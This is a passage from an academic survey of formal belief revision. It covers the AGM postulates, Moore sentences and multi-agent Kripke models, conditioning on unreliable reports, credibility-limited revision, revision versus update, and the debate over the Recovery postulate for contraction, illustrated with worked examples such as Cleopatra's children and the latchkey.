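Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, adds degrees of belief such as Bₙ and asks which operations on rankings satisfy the AGM postulates. Belief sets may contain sentences about belief, but inputs must be factual, because every operation would violate Success if Moore sentences were allowed as inputs. Camargo also excludes inputs that the agent is certain are false, so the Consistency postulate adds no constraint.

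Inclusion and Vacuity need rewording. Camargo's versions replace K+p with the set of sentences that are true, *after the revision*, in every world that had rank 0 before it and in which p is true. An agent that learns p then does not have to keep ¬Bp, which is no longer true after the revision.

Four of the six operations that Camargo examines satisfy the reworded postulates. The other two violate Success, because they make the input more plausible without always making the agent believe it. One of them adds 1 to the rank of every world in which the input is false. If the agent believed p with firmness 1 and the input is ¬p, the most plausible p-worlds and the most plausible ¬p-worlds end up with the same rank, so the agent has no opinion about p.

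The four successful operations differ a great deal. One of them shifts the worlds in which the input is false until the most plausible of them has rank 1. An agent that believes p with firmness 2 and then receives p as an input ends up believing it with firmness 1, so evidence for p has made it less sure of p. Camargo's postulates allow this because they evaluate sentences after the revision, which settles which worlds have rank 0 but doesn't constrain the other ranks. The postulates survive in the richer language largely because they restrict its new sentences so little. Camargo concludes that further postulates are needed, but leaves open what they should be.

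### Several agents

With more than one agent, beliefs about beliefs are unavoidable. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) generalises the AGM postulates for programs that plan actions by predicting what each agent will believe afterwards. Such programs typically use a single Kripke model, a set of possible worlds with one relation for each agent. The relation specifies which worlds the agent considers possible from any given world. The model represents what the agents believe about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. The belief set K is the set of all sentences true at the world marked as actual.

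Inclusion between belief sets is one of two notions in the AGM postulates that stop working here. For every sentence, K contains either that sentence or its negation, so one belief set can include another only if the two are identical. Thielscher and Son therefore compare belief sets only by their sentences of the form "agent a believes φ", where φ is factual. Two belief sets can then include each other and still differ in what the agents believe about one another.

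Consistency also needs a new definition. K describes a world, so it is always consistent, even if an agent in that world has contradictory beliefs. The generalised postulate therefore has to be about each agent's beliefs.

Thielscher and Son define expansion as a construction on models. To add "a believes p", they copy the old model, remove from a's view the worlds in which p is false, and keep the other agents' views directed at the original. In their example, agent b believes that p is false and that a has no opinion about it. After the expansion, a believes p and b's beliefs are unchanged, so b's belief that a has no opinion about p is now false.

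Thielscher and Son prove that a generalised form of full meet revision satisfies all their generalised AGM postulates, so those postulates are compatible with each other. It also satisfies all but one of their postulates for repeated revision. The result is weaker evidence that the generalised AGM postulates describe reasonable agents, because full meet revision makes a single agent give up so many beliefs.

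Thielscher and Son too allow only factual information as input, in the form "a believes φ". This excludes Moore sentences, but it also excludes harmless ones. Only a has trouble believing "p, and a does not believe p". Agent b can believe it consistently, but under the restriction b cannot receive it as an input or learn anything else about a's beliefs. Some of the applications Thielscher and Son have in mind seem to need such inputs. For example, they mention a chatbot that reasons about a customer's state of mind, and the customer may tell the chatbot what they believe.

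## Settling what new information is and when it applies

Restricting inputs to factual sentences keeps out Moore sentences, but leaves open what has happened when an input arrives. Suppose Lena revises her beliefs by "the café is closed". She may have tried the door, decided after some thought that it must be closed, or heard it from a stranger on the bus, and whether Success is reasonable depends on how she came by the sentence. The sentence also doesn't specify when it applies. The café may have been closed all along or may have closed a minute ago, and whether Vacuity is reasonable depends on the time the sentence refers to.

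### Known, accepted or merely reported

If the agent knows that every input is true, Success is justified because an agent believes what it knows. But K∗p is then undefined whenever p contradicts the agent's knowledge, and Friedman and Halpern build this restriction into their formal model.

Gärdenfors's reading in *Knowledge in Flux*, on which the agent revises only by sentences it has already come to accept, is less demanding. Success then holds almost by definition, but the theory does not cover how the agent comes to accept p, which can be the hard part. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and they land at the same moment. After one experiment she will probably not accept that weight makes no difference, though repeated experiments may persuade her. Her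 decision depends on what she already believes and how firmly, which one might have expected a theory of revision to describe.

The input can also be a report that the agent has to weigh against its existing beliefs. *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, 1998) argues that Success is then unreasonable, because it makes the agent believe the latest report whatever came before. A robot that has observed p twice as often as ¬p must still believe whichever it observed last. The paper's other example is a market survey that asks the same person about their salary several times. If people inflate the figure more each time, an agent that obeys Success ends up believing the least accurate answer. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) quotes a critic who finds such an agent "capricious", because it trusts new information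 completely when it arrives but afterwards protects it no more than any other belief.

Some of this disagreement is about how to state the input. Success is plausible if the robot's input is "the sensor gave a high reading", since the robot can hardly be wrong about its own reading, but doubtful if the input is "the room is hot", since the sensor may be faulty. A theorist can therefore keep Success by treating every input as a sentence about a report. But the agent then needs a way to infer the temperature from the reading, which Success does not provide.

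### Conditioning on a report

Boutilier and colleagues supply this missing step with rankings. Their agent ranks combinations of a world and a sequence of observations, so the ranking covers how surprising each observation would be in each world. The world stays fixed, the agent remembers everything it has observed, and observations may be false. When an observation arrives, the agent discards every combination in which it did not make that observation. It then subtracts the same number from all remaining ranks so that the lowest is again 0. This is a counterpart of conditioning in probability theory, with subtraction in place of division. If κ(A) is the lowest rank of any combination in the set A, then

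κ(A | B) = κ(A∩B) − κ(B)

The agent conditions on the event of *observing* p, which is different from conditioning on p. Conditioning on p would remove all the worlds in which p is false, whereas conditioning on the observation only makes them less plausible, to the extent that a false report would be surprising. After one observation, the agent believes p exactly when

κ(p) + κ(observing p | p) < κ(¬p) + κ(observing p | ¬p)

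The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be "weight makes no difference to how fast things fall". The scientist at Pisa gives p rank 3 and ¬p rank 0, so she believes ¬p with firmness 3. Each experiment is an independent report of p, which adds 0 to the total for p and 1 to the total for ¬p. After n reports, the totals are 3 for p and n for ¬p. Subtracting the smaller total from both gives the new ranks.

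| Reports of p so far | Rank of p | Rank of ¬p | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | ¬p, with firmness 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | ¬p, with firmness 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ¬p, with firmness 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | p, with firmness 1 |

The first two reports leave her belief set unchanged, but each makes her less sure of ¬p. The third makes her give up ¬p without accepting p, and only the fourth makes her believe p. Success fails three times even though she trusts the experiments from the start, in the sense that a true result would surprise her less than a false one. One of the operations that Camargo found to violate Success has the same effect.

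If each report of ¬p works the same way, adding 1 to the total for p and 0 to the total for ¬p, the order of the reports does not matter. After seven reports of p and one of ¬p, the totals are 4 for p and 7 for ¬p. She believes p because it has the lower total, even if the report of ¬p came last.

How far Success holds depends on how implausible a false report is. If its implausibility is 4, a single report makes the scientist believe p, though later reports can change her mind. If it is infinite, one report permanently rules out the worlds in which p is false, and she is treating her observations as knowledge. So in this model, requiring Success for a given input means assuming that the source is reliable enough to outweigh whatever the agent believed before.

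The illustration also assumes that the reports are independent. If a second witness only repeats the first, the repetition is no more surprising when p is false than when it is true, so its degree of surprise should be 0 either way. An agent that assigned it 1 when p is false would come to believe any rumour it heard often enough. Boutilier and colleagues grant that an agent cannot in general rank every possible history of observations, so they give special attention to the case in which each observation depends only on the actual world and not on earlier observations (the Markov assumption). This assumption makes the ranking easy to specify, but it also makes the reports independent, which repetitions of a rumour are not.

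Spohn instead proposed that the number attached to an input measure how firmly the agent believes the input afterwards. This satisfies Success whenever the number is at least 1, but two reports with the number 1 leave the agent no surer than one does. Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl objected that such a number describes the agent's final opinion, when it should describe the evidence. An experimenter can estimate how often an instrument gives false readings without knowing what its user already believes, but would need to know those beliefs to say how sure the user should end up.

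Receiving a report may also support beliefs that the report's content does not. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern give the example of a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston. The observation suggests that cable television has reached Nepal, but rain in Boston doesn't imply this, even together with the trekker's old beliefs. A trekker who draws the conclusion therefore violates Inclusion if the input is just "it is raining in Boston". Friedman and Halpern argue that AGM revision has to assume that an observation of p carries no information except that the agent should believe p.

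### Operations that may refuse an input

Other authors have stayed closer to AGM and changed only what happens when an input is hard to believe. Their operations are called non-prioritised because the input does not automatically take priority over old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four of them.

| Operation | What the agent does with input p |
|---|---|
| Semi-revision of a belief base | It adds p to the base, then restores consistency by dropping either p or some of the older items. |
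| Screened revision | It has a set of core beliefs that no input can remove. If p is consistent with them, it revises by p and keeps them all. If not, it changes nothing. |
| Credibility-limited revision | It has a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the result is K∗p. If not, it is K. |
| Selective revision | It revises by f(p), a sentence that follows from p and may say less. |

Suppose a colleague tells the scientist, "The two books landed together, so weight never makes a difference." If her core beliefs include the claim that heavy things fall faster, she rejects the whole statement under screened revision. Selective revision lets her accept that the books landed together and ignore the rest. The version of semi-revision in the table needs a belief base, because the earlier beliefs cannot be recovered from an inconsistent belief set.

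Richard Booth and Ivan Varzinczak, in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, study inputs that agents cannot readily incorporate into their beliefs. Suppose someone hears, "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today." They could accept the sentence and leave their beliefs inconsistent until they find an explanation, which violates Consistency, or they could put the sentence on hold, which violates Success. If they then learn that the king visited a local school that day, the story becomes credible.

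Some earlier work required the set C to include whatever follows from a credible sentence. This example conflicts with that condition, because "The king visited a local school and had lunch with my nephew" is credible but implies the sentence that was not credible. Nicolas Schwind challenged the condition in 2025. Booth and Varzinczak replace it with a weaker one, that the disjunction of two credible sentences must be credible.

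In the version of their theory closest to AGM, the agent has an ordinary ranking of worlds but treats some ranks as impossible. If the most plausible worlds in which the input is true have a possible rank, the agent revises as usual. Otherwise it keeps its old beliefs. The listener therefore rejects the story about lunch if the most plausible worlds in which the lunch happened contain no school visit and have an impossible rank. They accept the longer story if the worlds with both a visit and a lunch are less plausible but have a possible rank.

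For this to work, the listener has to rank a royal lunch without a visit as more plausible than one with a visit, which seems backwards. A listener with the opposite ranking would accept the first sentence immediately and infer that the king was nearby. That response is also sensible, and ordinary AGM revision can already produce it. The new operations are needed for listeners who want the explanation before they believe the story.

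### Where the decision to accept belongs

Screened, credibility-limited and selective revision can each be split into two steps, in which the agent first decides what to accept and then revises by it. In the second step, Success holds for whatever the agent has accepted. Booth and Varzinczak prove that the ranked operations just described are exactly those obtained by combining an AGM revision with a set of credible sentences that meets certain conditions. A follower of Gärdenfors can therefore deny that these operations reject Success, because the operation ∗ still obeys it and the new part of the theory determines when to apply ∗.

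Semi-revision of a belief base fits this description less well. The agent adds the input first and only then determines whether to keep it or give it up in favour of old beliefs that conflict with it. Keeping it could be called a decision to accept, but that decision does not come before the change.

The two-step account also has trouble with the scientist at Pisa. Suppose she uses credibility-limited revision, with C determined by her belief set. When the first report arrives, p is not credible, so her belief set stays the same. C therefore stays the same too, and she rejects the second report and every later one for the same reason. Credibility-limited revision also cannot reproduce her response to the third report in the table, where she gives up ¬p and accepts nothing, because it either accepts p or leaves K unchanged. Selective revision cannot reproduce this response either if p is the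 only atomic sentence, because the only sentence weaker than p is then a logical truth, and revising by a logical truth changes nothing.

A defender of a separate step before revision can let that step keep a record of refused reports, or let a refused report change the plausibility ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes operations of the second kind, which Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez proposed in 2008 under the name "improvement". They make a sentence more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it. But then the step before revision needs its own belief state and rules for changing it, which makes it a theory of belief change too.

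So one can keep Success by applying ∗ only to accepted sentences, but this makes the theory narrower. It covers how Lena should adjust her other beliefs once she believes "the café is closed", but not whether she should believe the stranger on the bus.

### Supposing instead of learning

Success is trivial on Bonanno's interpretation, which takes K∗p to contain every sentence q for which the agent believes "if p is the case, then q is the case". Success then requires only that the agent believe "if p, then p". The agent supposes the input, so nobody has to vouch for it. Levi similarly held that AGM is best seen as an account of reasoning for the sake of argument.

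Bonanno illustrates the difference between supposing something and learning it with a colleague, Louis, who never comes to social gatherings. Someone believes that Louis is sociophobic and therefore did not go to yesterday's party. If they *suppose* that he did go, they conclude that he was anxious and left early, as a sociophobic person would. If they *learn* that he went, they need an explanation, such as that he takes medication for his anxiety or that they were wrong about him, and they might not conclude that he left early. Bonanno also cites an experiment in which people's judgements about one event changed less when they supposed that another event had occurred than when they learnt that it had.

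A single function ∗ cannot return both answers about Louis, so the theorist has to choose which reading it represents. Success is unproblematic on the suppositional reading, but an agent with sensors or a database must respond to what it learns. As Bonanno points out, if Levi is right about AGM, such an agent needs another theory. The Ramsey test has a similar ambiguity. "Suppose that you learn that Louis went to the party" and "suppose that Louis went to the party" lead to different conclusions, and only the second fits what most people mean by "if Louis went, he left early".

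### When the world has changed

Even an agent that fully trusts new information must know whether that information describes the same moment as its old beliefs. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon use "revision" for incorporating new information about a static world and "update" for bringing a knowledge base up to date when the world has changed, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5 percent or a robot moves something. They argued that no single set of postulates suits both, and that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe update.

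The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with the example of an agent who believes that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. Let p be "there is a book on the table" and q be "there is a magazine on the table". The agent considers two worlds possible, one where only p is true and one where only q is true.

- In the first case, someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table. This is news about the situation the agent already had in mind, so the agent concludes that there is no magazine.
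- In the second case, someone tells the agent that a book has since been put on the table. The magazine may well have been there before, and putting down a book would not remove it. The agent should not conclude that there is no magazine.

To update by p, the agent takes each world it considers possible and asks what that world would be like after the change. Katsuno and Mendelzon give every world w its own ordering of worlds by closeness, in which w is closer to itself than any other world is. The agent moves from each world in [K] to the closest worlds in which p is true, and then believes whatever holds in all the worlds it has reached. Writing K◇p for the result,

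[K◇p] = all the worlds that are among the closest p-worlds to some world in [K]

Suppose that a world is closer the fewer of the sentences p and q have changed.

| World the agent considered possible | Revision by p | Update by p |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Remains possible | Stays the same, since p is already true |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Ruled out, since p is false | Becomes the world with both |
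| What the agent ends up believing | There is a book and no magazine | There is a book, and possibly a magazine |

Update violates Vacuity here. The input is compatible with K, and K+p contains "there is no magazine", but K◇p does not. Bonanno compares the two lists of postulates on the assumption that K is consistent, using the version of update in which each world's ordering can compare any two worlds. Closure, Success, Inclusion, Consistency, Extensionality and Superexpansion hold for both operations. The differences are these:

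| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Holds whenever the input is compatible with K | Holds only in a weaker form: if p is already in K, then K◇p = K |
| Subexpansion | Holds for every K | Guaranteed only if K is complete, that is, if it settles every sentence |
| Treating worlds separately | No such requirement | Updating K gives what the updates of the individual worlds in [K] have in common |
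| An inconsistent K | A consistent input restores consistency | K stays inconsistent, because there is no world to start from |

Update is monotone because it must treat worlds separately. If K is part of H, every world in [H] is also in [K], so anything true in all the worlds reached from [K] is true in all those reached from [H]. Hence K◇p is part of H◇p. In Gärdenfors's theorem about the Ramsey test, monotonicity leads to a contradiction only when combined with Vacuity, which update lacks. For example, suppose a newcomer believes that the library is open, has no opinion about the café, and hears that one of the two has just closed. Under update, the newcomer no longer assumes that the library is open, even though the news is consistent with that belief. According to Bonanno, Gösta Grahne built a logic that combines update with a form of the Ramsey test and concluded that Gärdenfors's theorem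 applies only to revision. A theorist who wants conditionals in the belief set may therefore find update easier to work with, provided that the inputs describe changes in the world.

### How different the two operations are

In 1996, Pavlos Peppas and colleagues proved a result that makes the contrast between revision and update look smaller. As Bonanno reports it, for any consistent belief set K and any revision function, some update operator gives the same result for K on every input. Bonanno reaches a similar conclusion by representing both operations with the same kind of function, which selects, for each state the agent considers possible, the closest states in which the input is true.

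Bonanno's example has two rooms, A and B, each with a motion-activated light that stays on until someone switches it off by hand. The agent believes that the lights are either both on or both off. Then it gets one of two pieces of evidence that the light in room B is on:

- A camera in room B shows the light on, and the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room. It concludes that both lights are on. From "both off", the selected state is "both on".
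- The agent sees a robot enter room B, which would have turned the light on if it was off. It concludes only that the light in B is on. From "both off", the selected state is "only B on".

In both scenarios, the state "both on" stays as it is. Unlike update, revision gives priority to states that the agent already considered possible.

The theorem about matching results applies to one belief set at a time. In the table example, suppose someone believes that there is either a book or a magazine but not both, and then learns that there is a book. Update matches revision for this person only if the world with a book that is closest to "only the magazine" is "only the book". Now suppose someone else is sure about the magazine but does not know whether there is also a book. When they learn that there is a book, Vacuity requires them to believe that both are there, so update matches revision only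 if the world with a book that is closest to "only the magazine" is "both". No single update operator can match revision for both people, because update moves each world in the same way whatever else the agent considers possible.

The result still shows a weakness in the update postulates. They allow an operator on which putting a book on the table makes the magazine vanish, because they do not require the ordering around "only the magazine" to rank changes sensibly. Like the revision postulates, they exclude absurd responses only when combined with a suitable ordering. Neither list mentions whether the world is static or changing, so Bonanno treats that contrast as an interpretation of the postulates.

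*Analytic AGM Revision* (Areces and Becher, 2012) relates the two operations across all belief sets by rebuilding AGM revision from the orderings that update uses. In terms of distance, update takes the p-worlds closest to *each* world in [K], while revision takes only the p-worlds closest to [K] as a whole. In the table example, "only the book" is already in [K], so its distance is 0, while "both" is one change away from the nearest world in [K]. Update keeps these two worlds, and revision keeps only the first. The two operations can therefore share the same information about closeness and differ only in how they use it.

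### Putting the time into the sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Katsuno and Mendelzon to attach a time to each sentence. The original belief is then that either a book or a magazine, but not both, was on the table at time t₁. In the first case, the agent learns that there was a book at t₁ and can conclude that there was no magazine at t₁. In the second, it learns that there was a book at t₂, which does not support that conclusion.

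Friedman and Halpern argue more generally that revision requires only that the truth of sentences not change, even if the world does. "The block is on the table" can become false when the block is moved, but adding "at time 0" gives the sentence a truth value that does not change. They show that replacing every sentence in a model of update with sentences about particular times produces something very close to AGM revision. It lacks only the requirement that the agent's initial ordering be a ranking, in which any two possibilities are comparable.

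The table example shows why that requirement matters. With times included, the agent has to order histories. Suppose it learns only that there is a book on the table at t₂, and ranks histories as more plausible the less changes in them. In the most plausible history, nothing has changed, so the book was there all along and there is no magazine. To get the answer that update gives, the agent must refuse to compare histories that begin differently. This refusal makes up for information missing from the input, since in the second case the agent heard about an event, someone's putting a book on the table. If the input includes that event, every remaining history contains it, whether the table first held a book or a magazine. An agent that ranks those histories equally then has no opinion about the magazine, and it doesn't have to refuse any comparisons.

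### What update assumes

Friedman and Halpern find that update depends on strong assumptions. As with revision, the belief set alone does not determine the result, which also depends on the orderings of worlds by closeness. Update also assumes that an observation carries no information beyond its content. Their most serious complaint is that the agent always explains a surprising observation by a recent change. This is because update, when expressed as conditioning on histories, corresponds to preferring histories in which anything abnormal happens as late as possible.

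A person puts a key in a drawer on Monday, receives unrelated news every day, and finds the drawer empty on Friday. Under update, they conclude that the key disappeared after Thursday's news. But the key could just as well have disappeared on Tuesday, or they could have misremembered where they put it.

Irreversible changes cause further trouble. Friedman and Halpern mention death and the breaking of a glass vase. If an agent believes that a vase is broken and then sees it whole, the agent should conclude that the vase never broke. But update starts from the worlds the agent considered possible, and the vase is broken in all of them. The Consistency postulate requires update to lead from these worlds to one in which the vase is whole, so the agent has to conclude that the vase mended itself.

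Friedman and Halpern note that assuming that observations are true is less of a restriction for update than for revision, because update allows the world to change. In revision the world is unchanging, so p and ¬p cannot both be true, and an agent that treats its observations as knowledge can never revise by p and later by ¬p. Such an agent can update by p and later by ¬p, because in a changing world they can be true one after the other.

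Often the agent does not know which operation applies. The person who finds the drawer empty has to weigh the chance that their memory is wrong against the chance that someone took the key. Revision as usually understood considers only the first explanation, and update only the second. If the language can refer to times, a ranking can compare the two explanations, with lower ranks being more plausible. If a false memory has rank 2 and a theft has rank 1, the person believes that someone took the key. If they then learn that the house was locked and empty all week, the theft may rise to rank 3, and they will start to doubt their memory instead.

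## Giving up a belief: what contraction represents

Someone who finds a drawer empty and starts to doubt their memory may stop believing that they put the key there, without believing that they put it anywhere else. AGM represents this as a contraction. The input p is harder to interpret in a contraction than in a revision, because p is a sentence the agent stops believing, and the resulting belief set, K÷p, does not record why.

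### What happens when an agent contracts

Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, list several reasons for removing a belief. An agent may have found a contradiction in its beliefs, may have lost confidence in a proposition, or may simply want to consider other possibilities. They also mention Levi's view that any reasonable change of belief breaks down into expansions and contractions, which makes contraction part of revision too. So "giving up p" can stand for quite different events:

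- The agent loses a source. For example, a witness retracts a statement, or a history book turns out to be a novel.
- The agent opens a question for the sake of argument. It has all its old evidence, but sets p aside to discuss it with someone who doubts it.
- The agent is about to accept ¬p and makes room for it, which is the first step of the Levi identity.

The choice affects even Inclusion, which forbids new beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually stop believing something because they have learnt something else, and one can argue that the resulting belief set should contain what they learnt. For example, a reader who discovers that a book is a novel now believes that it is one. K÷p leaves out this new belief, so it describes at most part of what happened to the reader.

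Recovery depends much more on the choice. It requires all the old beliefs to return when the agent gives up p and then adds it back.

### How the Harper identity leads to Recovery

Any contraction defined from a revision by the Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K∗¬p), satisfies Recovery. Let q be any belief in K.

1. K contains p→q, because p→q follows from q.
2. K∗¬p contains ¬p by Success, so it also contains p→q, which follows from ¬p.
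3. K÷p therefore contains p→q, and adding p brings back q.

The proof uses Closure and Success for revision but no assumption about how the agent ranks its beliefs. The converse also holds. According to Schulte's *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?*, under mild assumptions about the logic, a contraction comes from some revision by the Harper identity exactly when it satisfies Recovery. To see why Recovery is enough, take a contraction that satisfies it and the other basic postulates, and let K∗¬p be (K÷p)+¬p. If q is in both K and K∗¬p, then K÷p contains ¬p→q. By Recovery it also contains p→q, so it contains q. The Harper identity therefore gives back the original contraction.

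In terms of worlds, the identity adds the worlds in [K∗¬p], where p is false, to [K]. Adding p again removes exactly those worlds and leaves [K].

The Harper identity adds only worlds where p is false, which suits an agent that wonders only whether p is false. But an agent that has lost its source for p may also have to consider worlds where p is true in a different way from the one it had in mind.

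### Cleopatra, George and the coin

In the best-known counterexample to recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A knowledgeable friend then says that the book is a historical novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child (s∨d). Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. It seems reasonable for the reader to accept this without having an opinion about whether the child was a boy or a girl, but recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

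Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, trace the trouble to the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which survives every AGM contraction here. The corresponding conditional about a daughter survives too, so the reader still believes that Cleopatra had either both a son and a daughter or no children at all. If s and d are the only atomic sentences, s∨d is false in just one world, so all AGM contractions give the same result. Changing the entrenchment ordering therefore cannot remove this odd belief, even though the reader's only reason for it was the novel.

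In another example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. They receive information that makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. But they keep the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". When they then learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they must conclude that he is a mass murderer after all. Fermé and Hansson give a numerical version. Someone believes that x is divisible by 6 and gives up the belief that it is divisible by 2, but keeps "if x is divisible by 2, it is divisible by 6". When they then learn that x is divisible by 8, they conclude that it is divisible by 24.

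Niederée showed, as Fermé and Hansson also report, that an unrelated sentence can bring a belief back. If p is in K, then (K÷(p∨q))+q contains p, whatever q is. Suppose the reader believes that Cleopatra had a son and has no opinion about whether Caesar kept a parrot. If they give up "Cleopatra had a son or Caesar kept a parrot" and then learn that Caesar kept a parrot, they must again believe that Cleopatra had a son.

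In Levi's coin example, an agent gives up a belief in order to consider a supposition. The agent believes that a coin was tossed (c) and that it landed heads (h), and wants to know whether it would have landed heads if it had been tossed. The agent removes c, which also removes h, and then adds c back. Because the agent has kept the conditional "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads", h returns and the answer is always yes. But the agent accepted that conditional only because of how the actual toss turned out, which the question was supposed to leave open.

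*Suspending Judgement* (Baltag, Fiutek and Smets, 2026) describes a trial court that dismisses all the existing evidence for p as inadmissible and then hears new testimony for p. The new testimony restores p, but not any other beliefs that depended on the old evidence, which is still inadmissible. Baltag and colleagues therefore call Recovery "obviously untenable" on this interpretation of contraction.

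Recovery is more plausible when the agent sets p aside only for argument's sake. Suppose the book is a reliable history, but a friend doubts that Cleopatra had a child, so the reader stops relying on that belief while they talk. The friend then finds an inscription that mentions a child and concedes the point. The reader can now believe again in the son and the daughter, since the evidence for them is as good as before. But this assumes that K÷p describes what the reader is prepared to believe. If it describes what the two have agreed to assume, it should not contain "if she had a child, she had a son", because the friend never accepted that.

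### What defenders of Recovery can reply

Some everyday cases do fit Recovery, like the dollar in the pocket. In Fermé and Hansson's version, someone feels in the pocket where they usually keep their latchkey, does not find it, and stops believing they have it. Half a second later they find it, and their beliefs are as they were before.

The latchkey and Cleopatra cases differ in the direction of support. The person in the latchkey case believed that they could get into the house because they believed that they had the key. What they know about the lock independently supports the conditional "if I have the key, I can get in", so it should survive. The reader in the Cleopatra case believed that Cleopatra had a child because they believed that she had a son. The conditional "if she had a child, she had a son" has no support apart from the belief that she had a son, so it should be given up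 when that belief loses its support.

Makinson defended Recovery as acceptable for a "naked" theory, a set of sentences with no structure of reasons. He wrote that counterexamples arise as soon as contraction uses the idea that one thing is "believed only because of" another. A belief set does not record such reasons, so the counterexamples rely on information that the formalism leaves out.

Hansson replied that "actual human beliefs always have such a justificatory structure". It is hard to have intuitions about a naked theory, which lacks that structure, so Recovery has neither intuitive counterexamples nor confirming examples there. This seems right to me, and it counts against the latchkey example as much as the Cleopatra one, because the latchkey case is convincing only when one knows which belief supports which. Makinson's defence therefore protects Recovery from the counterexamples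 but also removes the everyday evidence for it.

In *Recovery recovered*, Glaister defends the postulate with another reply, that the examples misdescribe what the agent gives up. According to Fermé and Hansson, he represents the reader as giving up three sentences together: s∨d, s∨¬d and ¬s∨d. Each is false in a different world, so the contraction makes all four worlds possible and leaves the reader with no opinion about Cleopatra's children. Adding back only s∨d then restores neither the belief in a son nor the belief in a daughter. Adding back all three sentences restores both beliefs, as a version of Recovery for sets of sentences would require.

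This gives the right answer about Cleopatra. But choosing the three sentences requires knowing what the book supported, and the belief set does not contain that information. Reasons now guide the choice of input instead of the operation itself. Spohn also keeps the AGM postulates, including Recovery, and explains the counterexamples by pragmatics, what people convey with a sentence beyond its literal meaning. In the Cleopatra case, the explanation could be that "I no longer believe she had a child" conveys that the speaker has given up everything the book said about her children.

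Recovery makes no difference to an agent that contracts only in order to revise. After giving up p, the agent adds ¬p, which implies p→q for every q, so it does not matter whether the contraction kept those conditionals. Makinson generalized this in 1987. A withdrawal is an operation that satisfies the basic postulates for contraction except perhaps Recovery. If we take any withdrawal and put back p→q for every q in K, the new operation satisfies Recovery and leads to the same revisions through the Levi identity. Among all the withdrawals that lead to a given revision operation, exactly one satisfies Recovery, and it keeps the most beliefs.

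A theorist who cares only about revision can therefore adopt Recovery as a convention but, for the same reason, can't use the success of AGM revision as evidence for it. Makinson's result doesn't resolve the case of the novel's reader, who stops after the contraction and later learns that p is true.

### Why a weaker postulate does not help

Without Recovery, the other basic postulates let an agent give up nearly everything, so critics have looked for a milder limit on losses. Core-retainment seems a good candidate. It allows an agent to give up q when contracting by p only if q contributes to implying p. More exactly, there must be some belief set K′ ⊆ K such that K′ does not contain p but K′+q does.

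For belief sets, core-retainment implies Recovery. Suppose that q is in K and that the agent gives up p→q when it contracts by p. By core-retainment, some K′ that does not imply p does imply it once p→q is added. K′ therefore implies (p→q)→p. But in classical logic that sentence is equivalent to p, so K′ implies p, which is a contradiction. Because p→q never helps to imply p, core-retainment always preserves it. Fermé and Hansson list two more postulates that look weaker than Recovery but are equivalent to it given the other basic postulates.

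The argument works only if p→q is already among the agent's beliefs. A belief set always contains p→q, but a belief base contains it only if the agent holds it in its own right. In their 2026 survey of contraction postulates, *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, Rocha and Wassermann conclude that no single postulate captures minimal change for every way of representing beliefs. For belief bases, researchers mostly use core-retainment or a stronger condition called relevance.

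### Contracting a belief base

If the reader's base is {s, d}, contraction by s∨d removes both items. Adding s∨d then gives a base with that sentence alone, and the reader has no opinion about sons or daughters individually. Base contraction also gives the right result for Levi's coin, because the agent removes both c and h and puts back only c. In the latchkey example, the base contains "I have the key" and "if I have the key, I can get in". The second item stays in the base, so the agent stops believing "I can get in" when the first is removed and believes it again when the first is restored. Base contraction thus violates Recovery in the cases where Recovery looks wrong and satisfies it in the case where Recovery looks right.

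It does so because the theorist has put the right items into the base. Someone who stores "I can get in" as a separate item will go on believing it without the key. A base can also lose too much. If the friend was mistaken and the book is a history after all, the reader should regain the beliefs about the son and the daughter, but those beliefs are no longer in the base. *Base Belief Change* describes ways to return retracted beliefs to a base in order to keep what is good about Recovery.

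One can also contract a belief set by contracting a base for it and closing the result under logical consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists eight postulates that characterise these operations for finite bases, and Recovery is not among them. One of the eight, Finitude, requires that there be a finite set X such that every contraction yields the consequences of some subset of X. So the choice of base still matters, as it did for Abe and Bob.

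### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco keep belief sets and change how the agent uses its ordering. When it gives up a belief p that is not a logical truth, it keeps exactly those beliefs that are more entrenched than p:

K÷p = {q ∈ K : p < q}

An agent can give up the belief that p by finding the most plausible worlds in which p is false and treating as possible every world at least as plausible as those, including worlds in which p is true. Rott and Pagnucco call this severe withdrawal.

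Lena's example shows the reason for it. Her ranks are 0 for both places open, 1 for only the library, 2 for only the café, and 3 for both closed. When she gives up "the library is open", AGM contraction admits the world with only the café open but leaves out the one with only the library open, although she finds the second more plausible. Rott and Pagnucco argue that AGM contraction already gives up more than it must, since it admits *all* the most plausible worlds in which p is false, when one would be enough, in order to treat equally plausible worlds equally. They see no good reason to apply that principle only to worlds in which p is false.

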